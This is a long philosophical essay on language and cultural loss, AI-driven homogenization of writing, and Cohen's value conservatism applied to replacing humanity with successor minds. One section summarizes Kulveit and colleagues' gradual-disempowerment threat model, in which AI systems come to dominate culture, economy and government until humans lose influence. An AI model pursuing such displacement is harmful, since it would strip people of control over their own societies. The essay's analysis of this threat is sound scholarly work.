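There is no agreed way to count cultures, so people who measure their decline usually count languages. *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists a little over 7,000 still in use and classes more than 40 per cent as endangered. The most detailed forecast of language loss is by Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2022), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*. They studied 6,511 spoken languages and looked at how 51 factors, such as a language's number of speakers, its legal status, and the roads and schools in its region, relate to how endangered it is. They measured endangerment largely by whether parents still pass the language on to their children.

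Bromham and colleagues estimate that, without intervention, the rate of language loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month. By 2100, about 1,500 languages, roughly a fifth of the total, could no longer be spoken. Denser roads and more years of schooling predicted endangerment, while contact with other languages by itself did not. This may be because roads help people move away and schools often teach only in the dominant language. These are correlations, so they do not prove that building a road endangers a language.

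Forecasts of language loss vary widely. In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss feared that 90 per cent of languages might die or be doomed in the coming century. The totals also depend on where linguists draw the line between a language and a dialect. A determined community can change the outcome, as speakers of Hebrew and Māori have shown. A culture can also survive when most of its people stop speaking its language, as it has in Ireland, where most people speak English at home.

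The writer Kenan Malik thinks we should accept these losses. In *Let Them Die* (2000), he argues that the point of a language is to let people communicate, so a language with one remaining speaker has lost its purpose. He says speakers often give up a small language because they want a better life, which a larger language gives them access to. In his view, campaigners who want to save the small language confuse a person's right to speak as she chooses with a supposed right of the language to exist. The sociologist Abram de Swaan shares some of Malik's suspicion of efforts to save languages. Lehmann reports in *The value of a language* that de Swaan accuses linguists of urging communities to keep their languages "against their will, if needs be". Lehmann calls these linguists a fiction and complains that de Swaan passes over the suppression of minority languages in many countries.

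Malik is right that parents don't owe it to linguists to raise their children in a language that will keep them poor. But the fact that each family chose freely doesn't show that the families wanted the result. Suppose 500 families would all like their village to keep speaking its own language, but each expects the others to switch to Spanish. Each family then raises its children in Spanish so that they will have people to talk to, and the language dies even though every family would have preferred to keep it. A bilingual school could solve this problem without forcing anyone.

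If the families really did not care, Malik's description would match Levy's machine, where people give up their culture freely and are glad they did. We cannot learn from statistics about endangered languages whether anything would be lost in that case, though they can show how often real losses differ from it. Lehmann's complaint about suppression suggests that many do.

### Whether preservation means freezing

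Anyone who wants to preserve a culture has to say what it would take for the culture to continue. Waldron thinks that preservation often means choosing a favourite version of a culture and insisting that it stay that way. Cultures have always borrowed, quarrelled and changed, and a culture that could not do so would already be in trouble. Patten, a political theorist, describes a growing number of critics who make a related charge against multiculturalism. They say that its theories wrongly treat cultures as fixed and clearly bounded.

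The forum post *The Great Smoothing Out* extends this worry thousands of years into the future. It describes large numbers of people performing the descendants of present-day traditions, such as Japanese folk dancing, only because they feel the traditions are worth protecting, long after the conditions that gave rise to them have gone. I am not sure whether such a dance would still be part of a living culture. People have always done some things just because their grandparents did, and honouring one's grandparents is a good reason to dance. But if every part of a culture survived only in this way, the culture would be more like a museum. Joseph Raz, as Heyd reports him, sees no reason to preserve ossified cultures that can no longer serve their members.

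Patten proposes a solution to this problem. He identifies a culture by how its members come to be who they are, not by a list of beliefs and customs. A culture continues when each generation grows up under the influence of the one before, in institutions and a language that are to some extent the group's own, even if that generation later rejects much of what it was taught. This fits how we ordinarily think about languages. We consider English to have survived since Chaucer, though we no longer talk as he did, because every generation learned it from the last and altered it a little. Cornish died as a community language because parents stopped passing it on.

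If continuity is what matters, preserving a culture means making sure that people can go on inheriting a way of life and changing it. Kymlicka generally supports protecting a group from outside pressure, but not letting the group restrict its own members. For example, a government may pay for Welsh-language schools, but nobody should stop a Welsh teenager from moving to London. If all the teenagers leave and none of them minds, Heyd thinks it is difficult to justify any effort to save what they left. I think that something of value is still lost, but that it would be wrong to force them to stay.

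This way of preserving culture also makes it harder to compare a cautious future with a risky one, because a cautious policy would not keep today's cultures as they are. In a thousand years they may all have changed beyond recognition or merged into one. Avoiding extinction gives them the chance to continue, but people could still abandon them.

### Whether AI narrows expression

AI systems already affect how people write, and we can study whether they make people more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short pieces in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o as they typed. The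 rest wrote without help.

Agarwal and colleagues turned each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a modest but not trivial difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The suggestions moved Indians towards the Americans' natural style (0.22 standard deviations) more than they moved Americans towards the Indians' (0.12). In a separate test, a simple program guessed each writer's nationality correctly 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them.

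The program did worst on the emails, where its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time in the group with suggestions, so very little difference between the emails remained. An email about leave does not mention any national dish or festival, so this suggests that GPT-4o changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

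Some of the changes are easy to see. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the worship of cows. Another, who had suggestions, called it a time "filled with happiness and warmth". None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone named sushi as a favourite food, but it appeared in three of the 36 pieces Indians wrote with suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these numbers are too small to prove much about changing tastes.

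The average difference in similarity scores may well be accurate, but it is also less certain than the significance test implies. The 24 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote alone yield 2,784 pairs to compare, and the test treats every pair as independent, although each piece of writing appears in more than twenty of them.

Individual pieces of writing can become more varied while groups become more alike, so we need to be clear about what "diversity" means. The suggestions increased the variety of words within the Indian participants' writing until it matched the Americans', which reduced what Stirling calls disparity between the two groups.

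A different worry is that AI systems resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor with many rarer ones. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

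Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to be less similar. Two answers to one question look fairly similar even when they express different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains to be explained. Neither team gave the question to a comparable group of people. Poets have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and we cannot say that the models are less original than we are until someone measures how often ordinary writers make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

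These studies make it plausible that current AI systems push people's writing towards a common style, but they don't show how long the effect lasts. Agarwal and colleagues looked at pieces written in a single session that could be as short as 50 words. It would take years to learn whether writers keep the style after the suggestions stop or react against it. It is even harder to draw conclusions about the far future. A superintelligence could draw everyone into one global culture, or it could give every small language excellent teachers, translators and films. Which happens will depend on who builds it and what people ask of it, and the effects of a 2024 writing assistant are poor evidence about either.

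### Culture that no longer depends on people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a more far-reaching argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their main fear is that culture will stop serving people because it no longer depends on them, rather than that AI will make culture more uniform. Until now, every song, belief or fashion has depended on people to create it, decide whether it is worth their attention and pass it on. A practice that is very bad for its followers tends to run out of followers. This has limited how harmful a culture can become to its members, though it has never guaranteed that a culture is good for them.

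AI systems could remove that limit without any sudden takeover. They might first write most of the stories and songs, because they do it more cheaply. They might then choose what each person sees and become the friends she discusses it with. Eventually they might also be most of the audience, producing and responding to material that no human reads. Ideas would then spread according to how well they suited AI systems and the organisations that run them. Kulveit and colleagues think that similar changes in the economy and government would reinforce this one. If companies no longer need human workers and states no longer need human taxpayers or soldiers, neither has much reason to protect a culture that people can live in.

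This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured the process it describes. One reason to doubt it is that people often care who made something. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet millions of people still follow tournaments between humans. A taste for human work might keep much of culture in human hands as long as people have the money and influence to act on it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might lose both.

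Levy's machine removes people's culture but leaves them alive. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the reverse, a culture that keeps growing while people take less and less part in it. That culture might contain more styles, languages and ideas than humans have ever produced, and it could be extremely diverse by Stirling's measure, but the people still alive might have no part in most of it.

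## Is there reason to keep what exists when something better could replace it?

Whatever replaces a human culture might be better, with finer music, for example, and members who are kinder to one another. Someone who still objects to the change needs a reason to keep the old culture even though it is not the best option. G. A. Cohen (2011) tries to give one in *Rescuing conservatism*. Cohen was a Marxist, and his value conservatism, a bias towards valuable things that already exist, has little to do with party politics.

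Suppose a museum owns a painting by Tintoretto. A living artist could paint a picture that is slightly better, as everyone agrees, but only by scraping off the Tintoretto and reusing its canvas. If all that matters is how much beauty the world contains, the curator should let her do it, but Cohen would tell him to refuse.

### Particular things, personal ties and accepting the given

The curator might refuse because he values the Tintoretto as the particular thing it is, and not only for its beauty. Cohen calls this "particular value". Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, think it is better to read him as making a claim about how people should value existing things, although the name suggests extra value that the painting gains by existing.

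The curator might also value the painting because of its relation to him, if he has walked past it every morning for thirty years. Even things with hardly any other value can have this personal value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, mentions that Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser he didn't think especially valuable.

Cohen's third idea is that people should accept some things as given and not shape everything to their own purposes. Pugh and colleagues report that he imagines a man inspecting the parts of his body that are still flesh, including some of his brain, and replacing the defective ones with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen finds this ghastly. Many people with artificial hips would disagree, but few of them would want to treat every part of their lives as something to improve.

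All of this applies to languages too. If linguists invented a language that was clearer than Catalan, easier to learn and better for poetry, and every Catalan speaker could switch to it overnight, some might still refuse. One speaker might refuse because Catalan is valuable in itself, another because her mother sang to her in it, and a third because she thinks a mother tongue is something to accept, not choose. A Korean who has never heard Catalan could share the first speaker's reason but not the second's. The comparison with the painting is inexact, though, because a canvas holds one picture at a time, while people can speak two languages, so they don't usually have to destroy an old language to enjoy a new one.

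### The argument from cherishing

Cohen directs his main argument at people who care only about the amount of value in the world. He speaks of "intrinsic" value, but Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, takes the argument to be about final value. It runs as follows:

1. A thing with final value deserves to be cherished.
2. If a thing deserves to be cherished, people have reason to regret its destruction as such, and not only because the world then contains less value.
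3. Someone who cares only about the amount of value never has reason to regret a destruction as such, because a good enough replacement makes up for it.
4. So people should not care only about the amount of value, and they are right to have some bias towards valuable things that exist.

Step 3 is true almost by definition. If the curator cares only about the amount of beauty, he will be sorry while the canvas is bare but will have nothing to regret once the better picture is finished. Step 2 is also plausible. A man can say he will use his umbrella until he finds a better one, but he does not cherish his wife if he says he will do so only until he finds a better one.

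The first problem is with step 1. Nebel gives the example of a pleasant sensation, which has final value because it is good for its own sake. Hardly anyone would hesitate to replace it with a slightly more pleasant one. He also mentions sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements. We may be sorry when the rain washes a drawing away, but we have no reason to preserve it for as long as possible. So we don't have reason to cherish everything with final value, and Cohen needs to explain which things we should cherish. A language seems to be more like the painting than the pleasant sensation, but this is a judgement about cases that the argument doesn't establish.

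The conclusion also doesn't follow from step 3. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will rightly regret the other's death, but she should still save one of them. Regret shows that the lost thing mattered for its own sake, but not that the curator should have kept the Tintoretto. Quigley reports an example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Jill, a painter, cares about individual pictures and not about the total amount of art in the world, but she would rather paint new pictures than look after old ones. She might even destroy one of her own to make a picture that she knows will be worse. Jill is therefore not a conservative, even though she does not treat paintings as containers of beauty.

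Nebel makes much the same point with an example about Princess Diana's dresses. Suppose you own one of her dresses and lose it in acquiring another of hers that you value equally and in the same way. It is not obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful. Cohen is right that people should care about valuable things and not just about their value, but his bias toward keeping what exists needs further support.

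### Three kinds of conservatism

To find that support, Nebel distinguishes three kinds of conservatism, which give different reasons for keeping a thing. Cohen's own is existential conservatism, the view that if an existing thing has final value, there is reason to preserve it. Besides its problems with sensations and sandcastles, this view has trouble with things that no longer exist. Suppose the artist has scraped off the Tintoretto and finished her picture, and a restorer then offers to bring the original back, though only by destroying hers. Most people with conservative instincts would accept the offer. But the new picture is now the existing one, so existential conservatism gives a reason to keep it and no reason to recover the Tintoretto. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view had this result and thought it a shortcoming.

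Scheffler's view, attitudinal conservatism, starts from what people value. Part of valuing something is seeing yourself as having reason to protect it, and if the thing is worth valuing, you do have that reason. Scheffler adds that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with a painting that does not yet exist. This explains the bias towards the Tintoretto. It can also explain why the curator would want it back, since his attachment does not end when the paint comes off.

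Nebel objects that this view covers too little. He does not value opera, Christianity or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily prevent it. He also thinks he should save something you love even if its loss would make way for something you would love more and leave you very slightly better off, so the harm to other people can't be his only reason. The view also gives nobody a reason to protect a great work that everyone has overlooked, or a wilderness that nobody has seen. More seriously, someone who had never cared for any human culture, and wanted successor minds to replace us all, would have no reason to hesitate except that other people did care.

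Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, bases the reason to preserve a thing on what is good for that thing. He says that a thing has "status-value" if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as a person is. If we should care about something in this way, we should want things to go well for it, and since being preserved is usually good for it, we have reason to preserve it. Many philosophers think that coming into existence cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody to miss out. If the same is true of paintings, scraping off the Tintoretto is bad for the Tintoretto, but keeping it is not bad for the picture that nobody painted.

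This explanation of why existing things come first is elegant and avoids several of the earlier problems. It doesn't require us to do anything for the sake of a pleasure, since pleasure is good for the person who feels it. It also allows that a chalk drawing may be no worse off for fading if the artist meant it to fade. But the theory works for paintings only if things can be good or bad for a painting. Nebel is inclined to think they can, and that the same is true of ecosystems and friendships.

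Nebel does not discuss cultures, but a language community is at least as good a candidate for status-value as a friendship. It can flourish or decline, and its members often care about it for its own sake. If it has status-value, replacing it with a better community wrongs it in a way that the better community's existence cannot make up for. The theory would not protect every culture. Nebel remarks that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but nobody should care about it for its own sake, and a defender of culture can say the same about a society built on slave raiding. The theory also would not condemn every ending. Perhaps a culture can end naturally, as a conversation can, if its members gradually turn it into something else. But a reader who thinks that only sentient beings can be better or worse off will accept Nebel's principle and conclude that it protects Catalan speakers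 but not the Catalan language.

### History and attachment

Perhaps we do not need a special bias towards what already exists to explain why the curator should refuse. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by how much good they produce, can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as a source of final value. The new picture may be slightly more beautiful than the Tintoretto, but it lacks the Tintoretto's more than four hundred years of history, so the exchange may well reduce the total value in the museum. In that case, someone who wanted to maximise value would keep the Tintoretto.

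The blog post *Destroying one ecosystem and constructing another* describes a hypothetical law that would let developers flatten Blenheim Palace and build a shopping mall, provided they put up an equally beautiful replica nearby. Most people would find this disturbing. A maximiser who valued history could object too, because the replica would not have the palace's history.

Pugh and colleagues test how much history matters by imagining a case without it, using sculptures by Michelangelo. The test works equally well with a painting. Suppose an artist has just finished a picture on her own, previously blank canvas. Before anyone sees it, she thinks of a better one, which she could paint only by scraping the canvas. Few people would object very strongly to her doing so, although the first picture exists and has value. Pugh and colleagues conclude that shared history gives us much stronger reasons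 to keep things than existence alone does.

Sass does not think consequentialists can fully explain our reasons for preservation. There may be stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create new value, even after counting the value of their history. He suggests that this could be a matter of respect for a heritage, which means giving it proper weight in our decisions whether or not we admire it, or of the virtue of having the right kind of connection to the past. In a note he adds that a site's place in the life of a present community might strengthen the reason to preserve it. There would then be an additional reason to preserve a burial ground that people still visit, compared with an equally old one that has been abandoned. If he is right, a living language's history and its present speakers are both reasons to favor it over an invented one.

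Quigley's explanation is psychological. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts. Attachment grows through familiarity, so it is usually strongest for things that exist, but he thinks people can also be attached to things that do not. If someone has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a slightly better one, even though neither exists yet. Attachment also explains the wish to have the Tintoretto back. The curator would miss it badly at first, less as he got used to the new picture, and perhaps not at all after twenty years. Similarly, the grandchildren of a language's last speakers, who know it from songs and recordings, may want to revive it, but few people want to bring back Hittite.

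Quigley's account explains a great deal, but it gives little reason to prevent a painless loss. Neil Levy imagines an assimilation machine that turns willing members of a minority culture into contented members of the majority. Nobody still feels the attachments it breaks. Sudden extinction is an even harder case for Quigley's account. If everyone died at once, nobody would be left to grieve for the world's languages, so the pain of losing them could not be what made their loss bad. Anyone who thinks that losing them would make extinction worse needs a reason other than attachment.

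### Is it only status quo bias?

Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer things as they are, even when they have no good reason to. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, uses this finding against Cohen's view, arguing that this status quo bias would make people reluctant to replace existing things whether or not conservatism was true. If so, the reluctance is poor evidence for conservatism.

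Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias in 2006. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to make people cleverer whether it would also be bad to make them less clever. Someone who says yes to both should explain why the present level is best. Cohen replied in a footnote that their article did not apply to him, because they were asking which option had better consequences and he already granted that the replacement would be better. This is true, but it is not a full answer, because an intuition that comes from an irrational bias is no more reliable about what we should do than about what is best. Pugh and colleagues are not fully persuaded either, and they think the charge of bias is more serious for particular value than for personal value.

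A better reply is that a preference for the status quo would lead people to keep the new picture once it was on the wall, but many would rather have the Tintoretto back. Their sense of what is normal may take time to catch up, and they might feel differently after a year, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Quigley describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David O'Brien that removes the status quo more thoroughly. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it is destroyed for good. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. In both histories, the thing exists for an infinite time and the person choosing lives alongside it for her whole life. If she still prefers the history with no destruction, neither habit nor self-interest seems to explain her preference. Quigley accepts that some people have this preference but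 finds it very faint. Cohen thought that every sane person was conservative to some degree, but Quigley doubts that having no preference between the two histories calls anyone's sanity into question.

There is probably a weak reason, then, to keep a thing just because it exists and is valuable. History and attachment explain most of what the curator feels. He may also have a slight status quo bias, but his other reasons would still count.

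### Does a loss count once, or for as long as the thing would have lasted?

*Against Conservatism About Value* also asks when the badness of a replacement occurs. It might occur once, at the moment of replacement, or continue for as long as the original would have lasted. Both answers have problems, which are easiest to see with numbers.

Suppose the Tintoretto provides 1 unit of value a year, the new picture would provide 1.1, and replacing one with the other causes a one-time loss of 100. If either picture would last 500 years, keeping the Tintoretto gives 500 and replacing it gives 550 − 100 = 450, so the curator should keep it. If either would last 2,000 years, keeping it gives 2,000 and replacing it gives 2,200 − 100 = 2,100, so he should replace it. It is odd that the Tintoretto should lose its protection because it would last longer. In the blog post's own, more upsetting example,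 if replacing your child causes a one-time loss of 1,000 and a different child would be happier by 1,500, you should make the exchange.

If the loss continues instead, at 0.2 units a year, the new picture is worth only 0.9 a year on balance, and the curator should refuse however long the pictures would last. Suppose, though, that artists replace the picture on the canvas a hundred times, improving it by 0.1 each time, and that each lost picture would have lasted indefinitely. The final picture provides 11 units a year but the losses add up to 20 a year, so by this reckoning a picture eleven times as good as the Tintoretto is worse than a blank wall.

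One commenter on the post accepted the first half of the dilemma, arguing that conservatives need not say that replacement is always wrong, only that a marginal improvement does not justify it. Another suggested treating the badness of replacing something as proportional to the value it would have gone on to provide. The Tintoretto would then not lose its protection merely because it lasts longer, and replacing a child whose life was going well would count as worse.

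The second half depends on treating conservatism as a way of ranking whole histories, which Cohen does not have to do. He can agree that the hundredth picture is far better than the first and still say that each curator had some reason to keep the picture in front of him. Pugh and colleagues interpret him this way, as offering reasons that change over time. If someone ignores the reason to keep one thing and replaces it, people then have reason to keep the replacement.

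This is a good reply, but it has a drawback. A curator who weighed each small step separately might refuse the first, and so prevent his successors from having the hundredth picture, which he would gladly have accepted in a single exchange. A sensible conservative who can foresee the whole series should compare its beginning with its end. The same applies to a society that changes its language or institutions little by little, since it could miss a very great improvement by resisting each minor one on principle.

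### Changing human beings

Cohen thought his view applied to using technology to improve people. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he considers whether we should use genetics to eliminate envy. He says he would not want to remove all of our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. This argument can appeal to opponents of human enhancement because it does not require them to believe that our nature is sacred or specially designed. If humans had evolved differently, they could have defended that nature on the same grounds.

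Pugh and colleagues doubt that the argument rules out much enhancement. People who do not exist yet have no existing nature to conserve, so the argument is hard to apply to future generations unless humanity as a whole is an existing thing with value of its own, as the philosopher Johann Frick argues. Some enhancements also conserve what we value. A man who takes a drug to control the pathological envy that is wrecking his marriage gives up one existing thing to keep another that matters more to him. Cohen also put justice before conservation, and he thought it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck. If some people are born with far fewer talents than others, his view of justice may even require enhancement.

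The answer depends largely on what counts as replacing a thing and what counts as improving it. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college could install electricity in a week without harm, while a glass tower in the middle of the quadrangle would be an intrusion even if it took fifty years to build. They call a change "organic" if it is continuous enough with a thing's history, and they admit that the idea is hard to define. It still helps to distinguish improvement from replacement. Parents try to improve their children without wishing for different children, and a reformer can change a culture without wanting another in its place.

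Life extension is the case that matters most for gambles on superintelligence. Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view supports it because it preserves people who already exist, and that the view seems to favour extending their lives over creating new generations. A value conservative therefore has a clear reason to oppose replacing humanity with successor minds, but a less clear reason to oppose a gamble that might save existing people. If superintelligence could save people who would otherwise die, refusing to build it would preserve their languages and cities but let them die, while building it might save them at the risk of losing everything. Cohen's principle supports conserving both the people and their culture, but it doesn't settle which should come first.

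Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, argues that conservatives should favor some enhancements. He assumes that we should maintain our present values even if others might be better. He thinks automation threatens several of these values, including meaningful work, government that citizens can understand, and personal achievement. For example, a robot that never gets tired may replace a surgeon who has spent her life mastering her craft. If drugs could steady her hands and sharpen her concentration, the hospital might keep her, and patients would still get better treatment.

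Danaher agrees that the obvious alternative, restricting the robots, might be ideal for a conservative, but he doubts that it is feasible. He also concedes that machines may improve much faster than drugs do, and replies that this makes the work on drugs more urgent. But it would also make that work less likely to succeed, and a conservative who expected drugs to fall behind would do better to try to slow the machines down. Still, Danaher is right that leaving human bodies alone does not preserve human life as it is if everything around them is changing.

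Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, applies the bias to close relationships, where he thinks most people hold it more firmly than elsewhere. People don't usually leave a good friend because they have met someone slightly funnier, for example. Davies is responding to Nicholas Agar, who fears that people with radically enhanced minds would stop caring about what they now love. One partner in a couple might become so much cleverer than the other that their shared life bored her. Davies thinks this is a reason for caution, but not a decisive one. Clever people also enjoy food, sex and travel, and a woman who loves Bach might come to prefer more complex music and still share a love of music with her husband. He worries much less about drugs that only stop people from ageing.

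Changing slowly does not always help. Davies describes a young couple who go into politics and drift apart over the years, until they keep up the marriage only for the voters. They end up content and regard their early love as naive. Each change was small and they approve of the result, but if they could have foreseen it at the start, they would have had strong reason to resist it. A culture could likewise become something its present members would find empty, even if each generation was satisfied with the small change it made.

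Davies also compares enhancement to walking along a beach that gets slightly better the further you go. There is always a reason to go a little further, but if you always act on it, you never sit down. Most people stop somewhere, although they know the spot is arbitrary. This is perhaps the most practical argument for accepting what we have, and it does not require the place where we stop to be special.

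### How much better the replacement would have to be

Cohen never says how much value he would give up to conserve what exists. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with others. His examples involve replacements that are only somewhat better. He allows that a sufficiently great improvement can justify destroying what exists, though we should still mourn what we have lost. Pugh and colleagues report that he thought justice always overrides the conservative bias. So he would certainly accept some small loss of value, but not an unlimited one.

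Quigley suggests, as an illustration, that a moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is, and that treating it as three times as valuable would be going much too far. With a multiplier of 1.2, a curator with a painting worth 100 would turn down any replacement worth less than 120, and a Catalan speaker would refuse a language that was a tenth better than hers but accept one that was twice as good. A good enough replacement would outweigh any such multiplier, and those who look forward to successor minds expect them to be far more than a fifth better than we are. The bias also adds more value to things that are more valuable to begin with. It adds almost nothing to the value of a pencil eraser, but it could add a great deal to the value of humanity, if humanity has a value of its own.

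## Does humanity have value beyond the welfare of its members?

If everyone freely stopped having children, humanity would end in a little over a century, and a person-affecting view would give us no obvious reason to object. Many people would still think this a terrible end to history, some because of all the happy people who would never live, and others because they think humanity itself has value beyond the welfare of its members.

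The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and uses this distinction to sort views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. A plague that kills everyone is the worst possible plague, but only because it has the most victims, and extinction would not be bad if it happened because people stopped having children. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, however gently it happens. Derek Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of them oppose killing anyone to achieve it, and the philosopher David Benatar recommends only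 that people stop having children.

People in all three families can therefore refuse a survival gamble because of the deaths it may cause. Only those with further-loss views think extinction would involve a loss beyond those deaths, and they disagree about what it is. If that further loss is only the welfare of future people, human culture matters only as a means to that welfare. Culture could matter more if humanity has a value of its own, or if people owe something to those who lived before them.

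### Sustaining humanity without multiplying people

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) compares two reasons to keep humanity going. One is that the more happy lives there ever are, the better. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art is, and that anyone who properly appreciates this value will want humanity to last.

These reasons have different implications for how many people there should be at once. Suppose 100 billion more people will live, all equally happy. They could all live in the next century, after which humanity ends, or they could live ten billion at a time over ten centuries. If we care only about the number of happy lives, the two futures are equally good. Frick thinks we have a reason to prolong humanity's existence that is not also a reason to increase its size at any one time. He points out that people can respond to a thing's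 final value by cherishing, protecting or savouring it without being committed to wanting more things of the same kind. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza in *‘Humanity’*. We can want to preserve it without wanting a second one.

Finneron-Burns thinks human mortality is a problem for Frick's argument. There is only one humanity, so when Frick says we need not want more instances of what we value, he must mean more humans. But if nobody makes more humans, humanity ends. She suggests humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. Someone who loves a forest has to replace the trees that fall, even though she doesn't have to plant a second forest.

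The comparison helps Frick's argument. A forester has a strong reason to plant saplings when few trees are left, but hardly any when the forest is thick, because one more tree then does nothing for the forest's survival. Similarly, the final value of humanity could give people a strong reason to have children if the population were collapsing, but no reason to double a population of eight billion. This leaves open how many people humanity needs, and there may be no exact number, just as there is no exact number of trees needed to make a forest.

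In *A good exit*, Handfield doubts that it is better in itself for a species to last longer. He imagines two human species. One has about as many members as New York City and soon dies out. The other has about as many as the English town of Swindon and lasts far longer. Over their whole histories, both contain the same number of lives, and each life in one matches an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history.

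Many people would agree with Handfield about these two histories, but Frick's view doesn't depend on how we compare them. An observer choosing between two whole histories before either begins has nothing yet to protect, whereas humanity already exists, and we can protect it or let it end. Handfield accepts a similar distinction when he says that Cohen's conservatism is not the same as valuing long existence.

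### What would have to survive

At the end of his article, Frick asks what the survival of humanity means. In his example, which Finneron-Burns quotes, human beings continue to exist, but as separate generations that know nothing of one another and each start from scratch. People in such a world might compose songs, but they could not pass them on to later generations. Frick says that the species survives but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

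Finneron-Burns uses several other cases to find out what people mean by "humanity". In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus permanently destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a global tyranny. In the last, people transfer their minds to computers, which go on making art and scientific discoveries after the last human body has died.

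If humanity is a biological species, it survives in the first three cases and ends in the last. If humanity is a set of human abilities and achievements, together with the flourishing they make possible, the reverse is true. The choice of definition affects what people should protect. A bunker full of frozen embryos would protect the species well, but on its own it would do very little to preserve music or physics.

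Finneron-Burns combines the two ideas by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends in all of her cases. To explain why the bodies matter, she borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters to the universe and what matters to us. It may not matter to the universe whether humans or machines write the symphonies, but she argues that it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

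Her definition fits what many people would mourn, but it is odd to make flourishing part of what humanity is. If a tyranny made everyone wretched for a century and then collapsed, her definition would imply that humanity had gone extinct and come back. It seems more accurate to say that humanity existed throughout but lost much of its value during that time. Finneron-Burns mentions this alternative when she asks how Frick understands flourishing. This view also gives people living under the tyranny a reason to persevere, because what they hope to restore still exists.

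Frick's case of the forgetful generations suggests that culture is different. If a people forgets everything its ancestors made and did, its culture will not return when conditions improve, and a museum could not keep it alive. Handfield imagines that a meteorite will kill everyone whatever we do, but that the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could last a while longer if one person suffered a painful kick in the shins. He finds it extremely hard to believe that the paintings would be worth the kick. If he is right, most of the value of a culture depends on people being there to take part in it.

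### Why later people matter to those alive now

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In that case, a cancer researcher who expected to need sixty years to find a cure might well give up. Scheffler thinks that many activities would lose their point, including some that do not obviously depend on the future. He infers that much of what people value in their own lives depends on other people living after them.

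Knutzen (2023) observes in *Unfinished Business* that, on Scheffler's account, people are attached to a form of life with its own culture and history, not merely to a biological species. People who value this form of life will also want it to last. A village choirmaster, for example, would probably be disappointed to learn that people will still be alive in 2300 but nobody will sing.

Handfield agrees that this is one of the strongest reasons to prolong the species, but he thinks it is mostly a partial reason, depending on a person's own ties and projects. He remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. Similarly, extinction in 2100 would be a disaster for our hopes but would take rather little from someone who died in 1200. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Handfield discusses, compares the last generation to people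 who planned to have children and find that they cannot. Lenman thinks that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no very obvious difference when this misfortune happens, since some generation has to be the last.

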